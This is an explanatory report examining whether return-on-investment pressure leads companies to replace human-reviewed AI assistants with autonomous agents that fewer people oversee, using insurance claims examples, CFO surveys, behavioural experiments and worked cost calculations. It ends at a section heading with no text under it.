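# Does return-on-investment pressure favor AI systems that are harder to oversee?

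## How companies approve AI projects and what overseeing an AI system means

Companies generally want to know what an AI system will earn or save before they pay for it. The best-known measure is return on investment (ROI), the net financial gain from a project divided by its cost. One worry is that judging projects by their financial return leads companies to choose AI systems that act on their own over tools that help employees who still check the work, because the wages saved by the former are easy to count. If so, companies that budget in the ordinary way would unintentionally remove the people who catch an AI system's mistakes.

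An insurance company's claims department might employ forty handlers who read claims, work out what the policy covers and authorize payments. The department can buy an AI assistant that summarizes each file and suggests a decision, which a handler then accepts or changes. Or it can buy an AI agent that processes most claims from first report to payment by itself, and lay off most of the handlers.

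Vendors sell AI that assists workers and AI that automates their tasks, sometimes in one product. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) includes CLARA Analytics' September launch of "an end-to-end AI workforce", although the company says adjusters stay in control of decisions. Cozmo AI offers "AI employees" and puts the cost of a property damage estimate at under $50, down from roughly $100 to $200. Shift Technology's product both guides handlers and automates their tasks, and the company reports a 60% automation rate and 30% faster handling among early adopters. All these figures come from the vendors, but figures like these end up in funding requests.

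### From business case to audit

That request usually takes the form of a business case, a document that sets out a project's expected costs and benefits for those who approve the money. Companies tend to keep theirs private, but the UK government publishes its rules. HM Treasury's *Guidance on Developing Business Cases for Projects and Programmes* (2026) describes a careful process fairly completely. Officials start with a long list of options and narrow it to about five, including business as usual and a bare minimum, to prevent anyone from fitting the case to a solution they have already picked. In the claims department, this would mean comparing the assistant, the agent and the existing arrangement. Reviewers then examine the project at a series of gates. Gate 3 is the investment decision, and officials can sign contracts only after the final approval that follows it. Reviewers repeat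 Gate 5 throughout the life of the service to check that the promised benefits have arrived.

The chief financial officer (CFO) often decides whether a company funds an AI project. Steve Bailey, CFO of the dating-app company Match Group, told CFO Dive that he now wants a business case showing cost savings or efficiency gains for any material spending on AI tools. Companies seem to be weaker at checking the results afterward. Deloitte's *As AI enters a new phase, CFOs gather useful intelligence* warns that some department heads put too much effort into winning approval, and that some CFOs never check whether the project met expectations, though it doesn't give a count. Without that check, nobody finds out if the forecast left something out.

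The public and private processes also differ in whose costs and benefits they must count. British officials must write a financial case, which covers only public finances, and an economic case, which weighs costs and benefits to society. A company can consider only its own finances, so its case might leave out the loss to a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses, which an economic case would include.

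To illustrate the financial terms with invented figures, suppose the agent costs $1.5 million to install and $500,000 a year to run, and lets the department remove 25 of its 40 posts at $80,000 each.

- ROI: over three years the agent saves $6 million and costs $3 million, so the net gain is $3 million and the ROI is 100%.
- Payback period, the time a project takes to earn back its cost, ignoring everything after that date: the agent nets $1.5 million a year against $1.5 million up front, so it pays back in one year.
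- Net present value (NPV), a project's future cash flows, discounted to today's money, minus what it costs to start: at a discount rate of 10% a year, three years of those net savings are worth $3.73 million today, which leaves an NPV of $2.23 million.
- Hurdle rate, the minimum return a company requires before it approves a project: at 15% a year, a one-year project costing $1 million has to bring back at least $1.15 million.
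- Cash saving, a benefit that lowers a budget line: removing 25 posts saves $2 million a year in cash, while giving forty handlers back a fifth of their day saves no cash at all.

Deloitte considers it hard to set a hurdle rate for AI. In the claims department, however, the definition of a cash saving matters more than the choice of rate. Suppose the assistant costs $300,000 to install and $200,000 a year to run, and frees a fifth of every handler's time, equivalent to eight posts or $640,000 a year. If the finance department counts this time at full salary, the assistant has a three-year ROI of 113% and pays back in about eight months, so it beats the agent on both measures. (Its NPV is lower, about $790,000, because the project is smaller.) If the finance department counts only cash savings, the same assistant has an ROI of minus 100%. A manager could create cash savings by leaving eight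 vacancies unfilled, but then the assistant would be used to reduce staff too.

Public bodies make the same distinction. HM Treasury separates benefits that release cash from those that do not, such as redeploying existing staff. The College of Policing's *Appendix* on benefit types, written for British police forces, lists lower labor costs as cash-releasing and time savings as non-cash-releasing. It puts "reduction in risk" among the benefits that can only be described in words. This makes a reviewer's post harder to defend, because cutting it yields a cash saving, while a lower risk of harm, which is most of what a reviewer provides, is the hardest kind of benefit to count.

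### From assistive tool to autonomous agent

An assistive tool drafts or recommends while a person decides each case, whereas an autonomous agent plans and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Engineers have for decades divided the range between them into levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea machines, and adopts a newer five-level scale.

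*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents the newer scale, which defines each level by the role left to the user. An operator directs the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

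Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. A very capable agent can still have to consult its user before every step. Since the same model can run at any of the five levels of autonomy, someone has to choose one, and pressure for ROI can affect that choice.

The German insurer Allianz automates some claims decisions and leaves others to people. According to Allianz, claims handlers who use its Insurance Copilot verify the information and make the final call. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, in which seven specialized agents process simple claims and a person makes the payout decision. In German pet insurance, Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of claims in 2025 went through fully automated processing, with uncertain cases going to human experts.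 The word "agentic" is therefore a poor guide to who decides, since Project Nemo consists of agents but a person authorizes every payment.

These arrangements use different forms of human review, in which a person checks an AI system's output or action, before or after it takes effect, and can change it. In Project Nemo, a person approves each payout. In the pet insurance business, people handle exceptions, so they see only the cases the system passes to them. This depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty, and no one reviews a mistake it makes with high confidence. A company can also check a sample of finished cases, or have someone watch the system at work with the power to stop it.

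The forms of oversight require very different amounts of staff time. At six minutes a claim, approving 100,000 claims a year takes 10,000 hours, while checking 5% of them takes 500.

These forms of oversight also differ in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a required approval to a gate, because no decision takes effect without it, and supervision to a switch, because the system carries on unless somebody intervenes. Scales of automation make this difference look small. On one well-known ten-level scale, the computer waits for approval at level 5 and gives the human a limited time to veto at level 6. If the reviewer is absent, a payment does not go out at level 5 but does at level 6. Sample checks usually happen after a decision has taken effect, so they can improve future decisions but cannot prevent the one under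 review unless the company holds back payments until the check is done.

A gate is not automatically the safer arrangement. Baum and Laux note that a person who clicks "approve" on everything is a necessary part of the process but provides no meaningful oversight. They prefer a prepared supervisor with a working switch. They also describe people setting limits in advance, such as a ceiling on what an agent may pay out, and suggest that this may remain workable where agents act too fast for anyone to follow. Such limits are a form of control, but they do not count as human review in the sense used here because nobody looks at individual decisions.

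### Overseen and overseeable

An AI system is overseen if someone who can correct it checks it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight similarly, as at least one person monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. A system is overseeable if people could check, understand and stop it at a cost the operator can afford, whether or not anyone does. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is close to this second idea. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, as IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains.

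An AI system can be overseeable without anyone overseeing it. For example, an agent that keeps every document it relied on and waits a day before paying a claim gives people the records and time to check its decision, even if nobody opens the files. A department that assigns a reviewer to every claim has a different problem if those reviewers cannot tell a good decision from a bad one.

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), people monitoring a system need access to the right information, and they have to notice the warning signs in it and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention must be feasible in the circumstances, including in its effort and economic cost. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) likewise requires enough causal power over the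 system and suitable access to knowledge about the situation.

Project Nemo shows why the information matters. According to Emerj, the agents finish in under five minutes, and one of them, the audit agent, then summarizes all the decisions and reasoning for the human professional to review. The summary probably makes the review much quicker. But a reviewer who reads only the summary will struggle to spot an error it leaves out, so easy access to the original documents matters a lot.

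Cutting reviewers immediately reduces how much a system is overseen, without changing the software, and the company can reverse this by hiring them back. Some design choices make the system harder to oversee, such as keeping less detailed records, making instant payments that nobody can recall, or passing steps between agents in a form people cannot read. The loss of expertise also makes oversight harder, and it is slower and harder to reverse. Baum and Laux cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", in which she observed that automation often leaves people with a more demanding job and less practice at it.

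Insurance may be seeing the start of such a loss. *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports Glassdoor and Indeed research showing that postings for junior claims adjusters have fallen by close to 50% since early 2024, compared with 15% for entry-level jobs overall. Senior postings remain around 80% above their 2017 level. Insurers are still looking for experienced reviewers but are advertising fewer of the junior jobs that train them. The figures do not establish that AI is the cause, and in a separate survey, 49% of insurance carriers expected to add staff over the next year, while 11% expected to cut staff.

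### The hypothesis in four links

The claim that ROI pressure leads to less oversight needs four things to be true, and each could turn out to be false.

1. Approval overweights what is quantified. This has worried people in government: Itad notes that a 2025 review of the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraisal, raised an overreliance on benefit-cost ratios and limited attention to effects without a money value. The link fails if those who approve AI projects already distrust tidy savings forecasts, or give proper weight to benefits that lack a figure.
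2. Agents' benefits are easier to quantify than assistants'. A removed post is easier to count than a better decision. Some assistants do produce countable money, however. Allianz credits its Copilot with flagging factors that adjusters might miss and so avoiding unnecessary payouts, and an overpayment avoided is as real a saving as a salary.
3. The savings come out of human review. Claims handlers also chase documents, answer calls and retype invoices. If the agent takes over only that work, and the fifteen remaining handlers check as carefully as forty did, the payroll shrinks and the review does not.
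4. Nothing corrects the result. Costly errors, complaints, lawsuits, regulators or a proper later audit might each push a company to put reviewers back. There would also be little to correct if the reviewers had caught few mistakes in the first place.

Even if all four hold, the only result is that fewer people check the systems. The systems would become harder to check only if cost pressure also affected their design or the number of people who understand the work.

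## Why benefits with a number attached win investment decisions

ROI pressure favors agents only if the people who approve projects give extra weight to benefits with a number attached. Psychologists have tested whether people do this, but not on finance executives.

### Quantification fixation

Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants and registered their analysis plans in advance. Participants typically chose between two options, each better than the other on one attribute. The researchers randomly picked which attribute to show as a number and showed the other in words, icons or a bar graph. They tried to keep the underlying information the same, so that any shift in choices would come from the format. It was not obvious which format would influence people more, because earlier research had found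 that vivid stories often move people more than statistics do.

In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a five-star hotel at $400 a night and a three-star hotel at $100. One group saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, while the other saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. In the first group, 51.6% chose the expensive hotel, compared with 33.0% in the second. The effect also appeared when participants saw a single hotel and decided whether to book it, which is closer to a yes-or-no funding decision.

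The icons alone might have caused this result, since the gap between one cash symbol and four may feel smaller than the gap between $100 and $400. The researchers therefore tried other formats. When people picked a summer intern, 83.8% preferred the candidate with the better management grade if that grade appeared as a percentage range and the calculus grade as a letter. When the formats were swapped, 68.9% preferred that candidate.

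The promotion experiment is the most useful one for thinking about business cases. Two thousand people chose which of two software engineers to promote, one more likely to advance through the ranks and the other more likely to stay with the company. Participants had a key that gave the exact value of each verbal description, such as 70% for "likely". When both attributes appeared as numbers, 27.9% chose the engineer more likely to advance, and when both appeared in words, 32.7% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The share rose to 44.2% when only advancement had a number and fell to 21.8% when only retention had one. The distortion therefore came from mixing the two formats. A business case mixes them too if it puts a figure on wages saved but describes reduced risk in words.

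The effect persisted in another experiment where participants had money at stake. Each of 1,000 participants hired a real online worker and earned five cents for every trivia question that worker had answered correctly. They saw the candidates' scores in a math game and in a game about judging angles. When the math score appeared as a number and the angles score as a bar graph, 66.5% hired the candidate who was better at math, compared with 54.5% when the formats were swapped. Math scores predicted trivia performance better, so people who saw the angles score as a number earned about 6% less. The researchers found a similar shift among 701 people who chose, in person, which of two charities would receive a real $1 donation.

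Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to "comparison fluency", which is how easily people can use information to judge differences, including how easy it feels. They tested this with 2,000 people choosing between two proposals for a city park, one scoring higher on community benefit and the other on efficiency. Some participants saw easy scores such as 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same proportions written as 51/68 and 23/92. With easy scores, 84.1% chose the high-benefit park when benefit was shown as a number, and 75.0% did when efficiency was. With awkward scores, the figures were 72.7% and 78.4%, so the advantage of having a number disappeared and may have reversed.

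The researchers also checked whether people take a number as a sign that an attribute is important. Participants choosing between restaurants were about equally likely to call cost the more important attribute whether or not it was the one given as a number. A price range of $25 to $45 swayed people, as a single price of $35 did, so false precision does not seem to explain the effect either.

This suggests that a rough estimate of what reviewers are worth could help them get funded. A range of $200,000 to $900,000 in prevented losses a year might compete with a salary saving about as well as a single figure would. A bare probability might not, because a 0.4% annual chance of a $30 million loss is hard to compare with a salary saving until someone converts it into an expected loss of $120,000 a year.

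Finance staff may be especially prone to the effect. In a representative sample of 602 American adults, it was stronger among people who said they were comfortable with numbers, as most finance staff probably are. Measured skill with numbers made no detectable difference. However, most participants spent a few minutes on an online survey and had no particular reason to doubt the figures they saw, whereas a CFO deciding on capital has colleagues, procedures and memories of projects that fell short of their forecasts.

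Reviewers are probably at a greater disadvantage in business cases than the experiments suggest. The experiments gave people equivalent information about both attributes, but a business case may contain no estimate of the errors that reviewers catch. But Chang and colleagues suggest that people may resist numbers where quantifying something feels distasteful, as in moral choices. A hospital deciding whether to stop checking an AI system's diagnoses might react this way, though a company processing invoices probably would not.

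### How finance chiefs treat rare losses

Some of the losses that reviewers prevent are large and rare. Surveys of CFOs give a good idea of how protection against such losses would fare in investment decisions. *Presidential Address* (Graham, 2022) draws mainly on surveys of North American CFOs from 2019 and 2020, and compares them with a similar survey published in 2001. The surveys cover corporate investment in general and do not mention AI.

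Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of losing $10 million, and a $2.8 million safeguard would prevent that loss for ten years. The safeguard would save an expected $500,000 a year. For the same price, the company could buy software that saves $1.25 million a year in wages for three years.

| | Safeguard | Wage-saving software |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the start | $2.8 million | $2.8 million |
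| Yearly benefit | $500,000 (expected), for ten years | $1.25 million, for three years |
| Payback period | 5.6 years | 2.2 years |
| NPV at 9% | $0.41 million | $0.36 million |
| NPV at 15% | −$0.29 million | $0.05 million |

At a discount rate of 9%, the safeguard is slightly the better investment. It could easily lose anyway.

One reason is that companies trust their forecasts for only a short period. In 2018, US finance chiefs considered only the first two years of their forecasts reliable, and recalled that the figure had been about three years in 2013. In the example, even without the safeguard, there is a 90% chance that the loss would not happen within two years and a 60% chance that it would not happen within ten. A manager who trusts only the first two years will therefore probably see no benefit from the safeguard in that period.

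The way companies build forecasts adds to this. According to Graham, most key budgets and cash-flow forecasts rest on a base case, which describes the most likely outcome and not necessarily the average of all possible outcomes. An event with a 5% chance of happening this year most likely will not happen, so a strict base case puts the yearly benefit of preventing it at zero, while it counts the wages saved in full. Most companies also prepare downside scenarios, but often in less detail and mainly to plan what to cut if things go badly. These scenarios tend to be mild, with revenue still growing by 2% on average.

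Companies also seem to underestimate how often things go badly. Graham asked CFOs for a 2019 revenue growth rate that their company had only a 10% chance of falling below, and 28% of the US companies fell below theirs. He cautions that his series is too short to establish the pattern firmly, but only 26% of stock market returns landed inside ranges from the same CFOs that should have contained 80% of them. He also recounts how an investment banker tried to get energy companies to plan for cheaper oil. With oil at $100 a barrel, their worst case was $80. After weeks of argument they agreed to consider $70, and shortly afterward the price fell well below that and stayed there for years.

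In the example, a manager who put the chance of the $10 million loss at 2% instead of 5% would expect the safeguard to save $200,000 a year. That comes to $2 million over ten years, less than the safeguard costs, so it would not pay for itself at any discount rate. But forecasting revenue is different from forecasting an AI system's errors, and Graham's surveys do not show that companies misjudge the two in the same way.

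Payback rules are another obstacle. In Graham's survey, 64% of large companies and 66% of small ones said they always or almost always calculate the payback period when choosing projects. The figure for large companies was 46% in the 2001 survey. Most large companies (77%) also calculate NPV, which counts later benefits, but only 40% of small companies do so regularly, so small companies are more likely to rely on payback without such a measure. Under a three-year payback limit, the software in the example would qualify and the safeguard would not. Someone would also have to accept the safeguard's expected saving as a real one, since in most years the company would see no money come back.

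The average hurdle rate in Graham's survey was 15%, while the average cost of capital, the return that a company's lenders and shareholders require, was 9%. The gap has been about six percentage points for at least two decades. Over 35 years, hurdle rates moved by only two or three points while market interest rates fell by about ten. One company kept its rate at 17% for decades before cutting it in 2015. Finance chiefs' reasons for the gap included limited management time, a wish to pursue only the best projects, and a margin for errors in the analysis.

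A high discount rate most reduces the value of benefits that arrive late. Raising the rate from 9% to 15% lowers the safeguard's value by $700,000 and the software's by $310,000, so the software passes and the safeguard fails. Companies would approve some worthwhile safeguards if they used their actual cost of capital.

This argument applies less well to reviewers. A company pays a reviewer's salary in the same year the reviewer catches errors, so the discount rate matters little unless those errors would have become costly much later, for instance through a lawsuit. Payback rules and high hurdle rates mainly hurt safeguards that a company must pay for in advance, such as review software, detailed record-keeping and training. For salaried reviewers, a base case that leaves out rare losses is probably the bigger problem.

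### The dispute over computer-integrated manufacturing

Manufacturers argued about a similar problem in the 1980s, but automation was then the investment whose benefits were hard to count. Computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM) connects design, machinery and production planning through shared computer systems. Its supporters expected it to lower some labor costs, but they based much of their case on better quality, faster delivery and quicker switching between products, which were difficult to include in a cash-flow forecast.

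Robert Kaplan, an accounting scholar at Harvard, asked in the title of a 1986 *Harvard Business Review* article whether companies had to justify computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM) "by faith alone". As a compromise, he suggested that managers first calculate how far the measurable benefits fall short of the cost, and then judge whether the remaining benefits, such as flexibility, are worth at least that much. This is easier than estimating what those benefits are worth.

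The same method works for rare losses. At a 9% discount rate, the $2.8 million safeguard breaks even if it saves about $436,000 a year. The company only has to decide whether the probability of the $10 million loss is above roughly 4.4% a year, without knowing the exact figure.

Other writers blamed the way companies used their financial tools. Noble (1989), in *Techniques for Cost Justifying CIM*, wrote that many companies had avoided CIM because they found it hard to justify on cost, and recommended changing the techniques used to justify it. According to Zelski's (2001) summary of their 1987 article, Howell and Soucy still favored discounted cash flows but wanted better inputs. They complained that managers often ignored what an investment would be worth at the end of the forecast period, and that overly conservative discount rates made long-lived projects look worse than they were.

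Howell and Soucy also criticized the assumption that a company that doesn't invest will carry on as before, since its sales could fall if its competitors invest. They recommended comparing the project with a "moving baseline", a realistic forecast of what will happen without it. A company considering whether to remove human review needs to make a similar correction. Its current losses are low partly because reviewers catch errors, so it can't assume that losses will stay the same without them.

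Some critics wanted to go further and judge such investments on strategic arguments alone. *Justification of Strategic Investments in Flexible Manufacturing Technology* (1992) describes opinion as still divided over whether strategic or financial criteria should prevail. A serious objection to relying on strategy was that people can claim strategic benefits for almost any project, including a bad one.

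The dispute produced more argument than measurement. Showing that financial tests had blocked good projects would have required comparing companies that rejected CIM with similar companies that adopted it. The low uptake has other possible explanations. Noble also describes CIM as complex and high-risk, which is a good reason for a company to hold back. Jones (2002), summarizing a 1989 article by Engwall, reports a third explanation, that manufacturers lagged because they focused on the short term. A short-term focus could delay a project even if all its benefits were quantified.

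If the critics were right, though, a preference for countable benefits does not always favor automation, and in the 1980s it held automation back because saved wages were only part of what computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM) offered. The preference helps an AI agent if the business case for it rests mainly on cutting jobs. An agent sold on the quality of its decisions will face much the same difficulty as an assistive tool.

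### Intangible benefits of information technology

Anandarajan and Wen (1999), in *Evaluation of information technology investment*, present a case study in which they put figures on many benefits and hidden costs that ordinary appraisals had left out. They did this by talking to staff in every department the new system would affect. To allow for uncertainty, they used probabilities and sensitivity analysis, which means changing one assumption at a time to see whether the conclusion still holds. The result was still a net present value (NPV), so the finance department didn't have to learn a new method.

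In a claims department, this would mean asking handlers what errors they correct and what those errors would have cost. That is not especially difficult, though handlers who fear for their jobs have a reason to exaggerate. A single case study shows that a company can do the exercise, but not how many companies do.

Ryan and Harrison (2000), in *Considering Social Subsystem Costs and Benefits in Information Technology Investment Decisions*, studied the "hidden" costs and benefits that arise when new technology changes the human side of an organization. In a larger study of 200 firms, *Information-Technology Investment Decisions*, Ryan, Harrison and Schkade (2002) reported that earlier research had found that some organizations account for these effects adequately and consistently, while many do not. In their own data, they linked the difference to how much the technology disrupts people's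 work, how much it matters to the firm's strategy, and whether the firm has a culture of continuous learning. Firm size and industry made no difference.

So companies often neglect unmeasured effects, but not always, and it depends partly on the project. More disruptive projects seem likely to make companies look harder at the human side. If so, replacing most of a department would receive more scrutiny than giving the same staff an assistant, which could count against the worry about agents. But companies could easily consider only morale, retraining and severance, and miss the errors that the departing staff used to catch.

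### When the numbers do not decide

All of this assumes that financial figures drive the decision, and often they don't. Some of the CFOs in Graham's survey said strategic considerations come first and NPV serves as a tie-breaker or a way to justify a decision. Graham also cites a 2015 survey he conducted with colleagues, in which 70% of US firms said the reputation of the manager asking for money affects how they allocate capital. Nearly half said managers' gut feeling plays a part.

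An executive who values careful checking can therefore keep the reviewers without proving that they pay for themselves. An executive who has already decided to adopt agents can also ask for an ROI estimate afterward. Human review might still shrink in that case, but ROI pressure would not be the cause, and a better estimate of the reviewers' value probably wouldn't prevent it.

Senior managers also distrust the figures they receive. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* reports a 2010 survey of 115 finance chiefs at Western European companies with several lines of business. Just over half said that the cash-flow and NPV forecasts in their divisions' proposals were too high, and only about a third of those who received such forecasts considered them relatively reliable. The most popular way to get honest forecasts was to tie division managers' pay to the performance of the whole company,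 which 73% of the finance chiefs rated as very or highly important. Setting the hurdle rate above the true cost of capital got the same rating from 53%. Top managers also relied heavily on their own strategic knowledge and on their opinion of the division manager.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the worry, in which whoever submits the largest savings figure gets the money. A claims director who promises to cut 25 jobs may well face a skeptical finance chief. The survey is old and had a response rate of 11.6%, but there is no obvious reason to think finance chiefs have become more trusting since.

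However, requiring verifiable information, a common defense against inflated forecasts, could make spending on reviewers harder to justify. In the same survey, 69% of the finance chiefs rated it very or highly important that proposals contain information headquarters can verify. Headquarters can confirm from the payroll that a post was removed, but it can't easily verify a loss that never happened. The requirement would then work against an honest estimate of prevented losses, even a conservative one.

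High hurdle rates can work in the opposite direction, because they block risky agents as well as safeguards. An agent that takes two years to install and might return 12% a year would fail a 15% test. Graham suggests that companies may set high hurdles partly because they have been poor at anticipating bad outcomes. For example, the hypothetical wage-saving software just passes at 15%, but the company's capital costs only 9%, so the company could lose about $144,000 a year to problems nobody had forecast and still break even. If the software were an agent, that margin would cover an increase of about 1.4 percentage points in the yearly chance of a $10 million loss.

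The margin does offer protection, but it is crude. It is the same size for a careful agent as for a reckless one, and it covers only losses the company has to pay for. It also does little to stop a project whose forecast savings are far above the hurdle, which can happen when the project cuts a large share of a department's staff.

Some projects skip these checks. The European finance chiefs reported that, on average, 39% of capital spending needed no explicit approval from headquarters. The median threshold above which headquarters decided on a single investment was €500,000, rising to €2 million among large companies. Headquarters approved 78% of the proposals it received. A division that rents an AI agent for €300,000 a year may not need approval from anyone above it, particularly if the company treats the subscription as an operating cost rather than an investment.

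## How a business case counts the people who check the AI

A business case that counts reviewers' salaries but not the errors they prevent understates the reviewers' value. The size of the understatement depends on how many errors the AI system makes, how many the reviewers catch, and what each error would have cost.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A claims department employs 20 people at $80,000 a year each to handle 200,000 claims. That comes to $1.6 million, or $8 a claim. The department is considering three ways to use AI.

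- An assistant costs $200,000 a year and saves a quarter of everyone's time, worth $400,000 in salaries. No posts go, so the finance department credits only $100,000, for overtime and temporary staff that the department will no longer need.
- An unchecked agent costs $400,000 a year and lets the department remove 15 posts, which saves $1.2 million. The five people who stay answer calls and chase documents.
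- A reviewed agent is the same software, but the department keeps five of the 15 posts so that people can check each decision before it takes effect. The saving drops to $800,000.

If the finance department counts only cash, the assistant loses $100,000 a year, the reviewed agent gains $400,000 and the unchecked agent gains $800,000, so the reviewers seem to cost $400,000 a year and bring in nothing.

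The reviewed agent's ROI also depends on where the finance department enters the reviewers' pay. If it doesn't count their posts as removed, the project gains $400,000 on a cost of $400,000, an ROI of 100%. If it counts all 15 posts as removed and adds the reviewers' pay to the project's costs, the gain is the same, but the cost doubles and the ROI falls to 50%. The unchecked agent's ROI is 200% under both methods.

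Suppose each serious error, such as paying a fraudulent claim, costs the company $5,000. Staff using the assistant make 40 such errors a year. The agent makes 200, or one in every thousand claims, and the reviewers catch 70% of these errors, which leaves 60.

| Per year | Assistant | Unchecked agent | Reviewed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the software | $200,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Savings credited as cash | $100,000 | $1,200,000 | $800,000 |
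| **Counted return** | **−$100,000** | **+$800,000** | **+$400,000** |
| Other staff time saved | $300,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Cost of serious errors | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| **Return with errors and time included** | **$0** | **−$200,000** | **+$100,000** |

Counting the errors moves the reviewed agent into first place. The unchecked agent falls from first place to last if the finance department also values the assistant's time savings in full. If it doesn't, the assistant comes last, at −$300,000. A company could therefore estimate its errors honestly, keep its reviewers, and still reject the assistant.

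The table leaves out the errors the department makes today. In a comparison with business as usual, avoiding those errors would add the same amount to all three returns. Some losses might become gains, but the ranking would stay the same.

The company can also work out how costly an error must be before the reviewers pay for themselves:

*break-even loss per error = yearly cost of the reviewers ÷ (errors the agent makes × share the reviewers catch)*

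Here that is $400,000 ÷ (200 × 0.7), or about $2,860. As with Kaplan's approach to factory automation, managers only have to judge whether a typical serious error costs more than that. Only the company's own loss counts, though. If customers bore half of the $5,000, the company would save money by cutting the reviewers.

The result depends heavily on the catch rate. If the reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, they prevent 40 a year and the break-even loss per error rises to $10,000. The remaining 160 errors cost $800,000, so the reviewed agent loses $400,000, twice as much as the unchecked one. At $5,000 an error, the reviewers have to catch at least 40% of the errors to cover their pay.

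Five reviewers working about 1,700 hours a year each would have roughly 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with the ten minutes the original staff had. Each would look at 40,000 claims a year to find about 40 errors, less than one a week. A 70% catch rate might well be optimistic under these conditions, and a company that wants to rely on a catch rate should measure it, for example by planting known errors.

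Checking fewer claims might work better. If half of the serious errors occur in the 20,000 largest claims, two reviewers could spend about ten minutes on each of those claims. At a 70% catch rate, they would prevent 70 errors for $160,000. The break-even loss would be about $2,290 per error, lower than for five people checking every claim.

Sometimes removing the reviewers is the right decision. If a better model cuts the agent's errors from 200 a year to 50, five reviewers with a 70% catch rate prevent only 35 errors a year, and each of those errors would have to cost the company over $11,400 to justify keeping the reviewers. A company that cuts reviewers after such an improvement has not necessarily miscounted anything, provided it measured the improvement and didn't rely only on the vendor's claim.

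### Why saved time rarely becomes cash

In the example, the finance department credits only a quarter of the time the assistant saves, because the savings are spread across staff, at about ten hours a week each. To turn those hours into cash, a manager has to reassign claims until five people have no work, and then cut their posts.

In November 2026, the research and advisory firm Gartner warned finance chiefs that AI productivity gains in most organizations are too small to affect financial results much or to reduce headcount consistently (Gibson, 2026, *Three steps for CFOs to turn AI time savings into business*). Its analyst Grace Gstalder said, "AI-generated capacity is a resource, not a return." In a Gartner survey of 1,303 senior leaders in early 2026, 23% said AI had reduced headcount in their function and 17% said it had increased it.

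The time savings may also be smaller than a business case assumes. Gartner's *Forget Layoffs* reports that teams using AI save about five hours per person a week and spend most of that time on tasks of no value to the business. According to HRD's *Employers warned*, 19% of employees whom Gartner surveyed in the first quarter of 2026 reported saving no time. Five hours is an eighth of a 40-hour week, half of what the example assumes. At that rate the assistant would save $200,000 of time and lose $200,000 a year overall, no better than the unchecked agent. A finance chief who is skeptical of assistive tools is therefore not always biased against them.

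Saved time is worth more to a growing company. If each claim takes three-quarters as long as before, the 20 staff can handle about 267,000 claims. If the number of claims rises by a third, the department avoids hiring nearly seven people, who would have cost more than $530,000 a year. To count that as a saving, the finance department would have to believe that the company would otherwise have hired them.

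Some business cases do include benefits like this. Forrester's *Total Economic Impact* study of Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, counts the overtime and new hires that a composite customer avoids because fewer people contact it. The study values that reduction in contacts at $10.3 million over three years, more than the $6.5 million from AI agents that resolve 30% of inquiries by themselves. It also lists three minutes saved per inquiry by tools that help staff with harder cases. So writers of business cases can include an assistant's benefits, though a buyer's finance department may not accept them.

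Agents, too, can save time without saving cash. A business case for an agent counts posts that a manager promises to remove, but the manager may not remove them all. If the department in the example removes only five of the promised 15 posts, the unchecked agent saves $400,000 in salaries and costs $400,000 to run, so it earns nothing even before the cost of errors. Such shortfalls seem to be common. TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) reports that just 3% of organizations exceed their cost-saving targets through productivity gains. Its conclusion that the other 97% cannot achieve savings through productivity alone doesn't follow, because an organization can save money without exceeding its target.

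Gartner advises deciding in advance where the freed time should go, writing this into each team's objectives, and then tracking results such as avoided costs or reduced risk. Gibson lists better risk management among the suggested uses. The claims department, for example, could spend the saved hours checking large claims. A quarter of 20 people's time equals five full posts, the same amount of labor as the five reviewers provide, but without a separate budget line that someone could cut. However, the department would give up any cash saving, and it would need to record the errors it found to show that the time was well spent.

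Companies that fund AI by cutting costs have less room to keep staff who check it. *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Gartner research in which 54% of businesses with annual revenue of at least $250 million planned to fund AI through cost-cutting and reductions in sales and administrative staff. Only 4% of organizations were funding it with savings from AI they already had. A department that has to fund AI from its own payroll can't pay for an assistant that removes no jobs. But 46% said they had new money for AI, so many departments probably don't face this constraint.

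How soon an investment pays off matters as well. In another Gartner survey, of 160 senior finance leaders, extracting data, automating payments and invoices, and writing reports generally paid off within nine to ten months, while forecasting and generating insights took longer. *CFOs must take a more disciplined approach to finance AI investment* (Gibson, 2026) reports Gartner's warning that the appeal of quick returns could crowd out uses that improve decisions or manage risk. This problem differs slightly from a preference for agents, because an AI tool that drafts a report for an employee to check can also pay off quickly, and a forecasting system can take years to mature whether or not anyone reviews its output. Gartner (2026) also argues that the benefit of a faster task often levels off unless it changes a broader business decision, which would limit the value of an assistant even if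 the finance department counted every hour it saved.

### Contracts and metrics that reward cases without people

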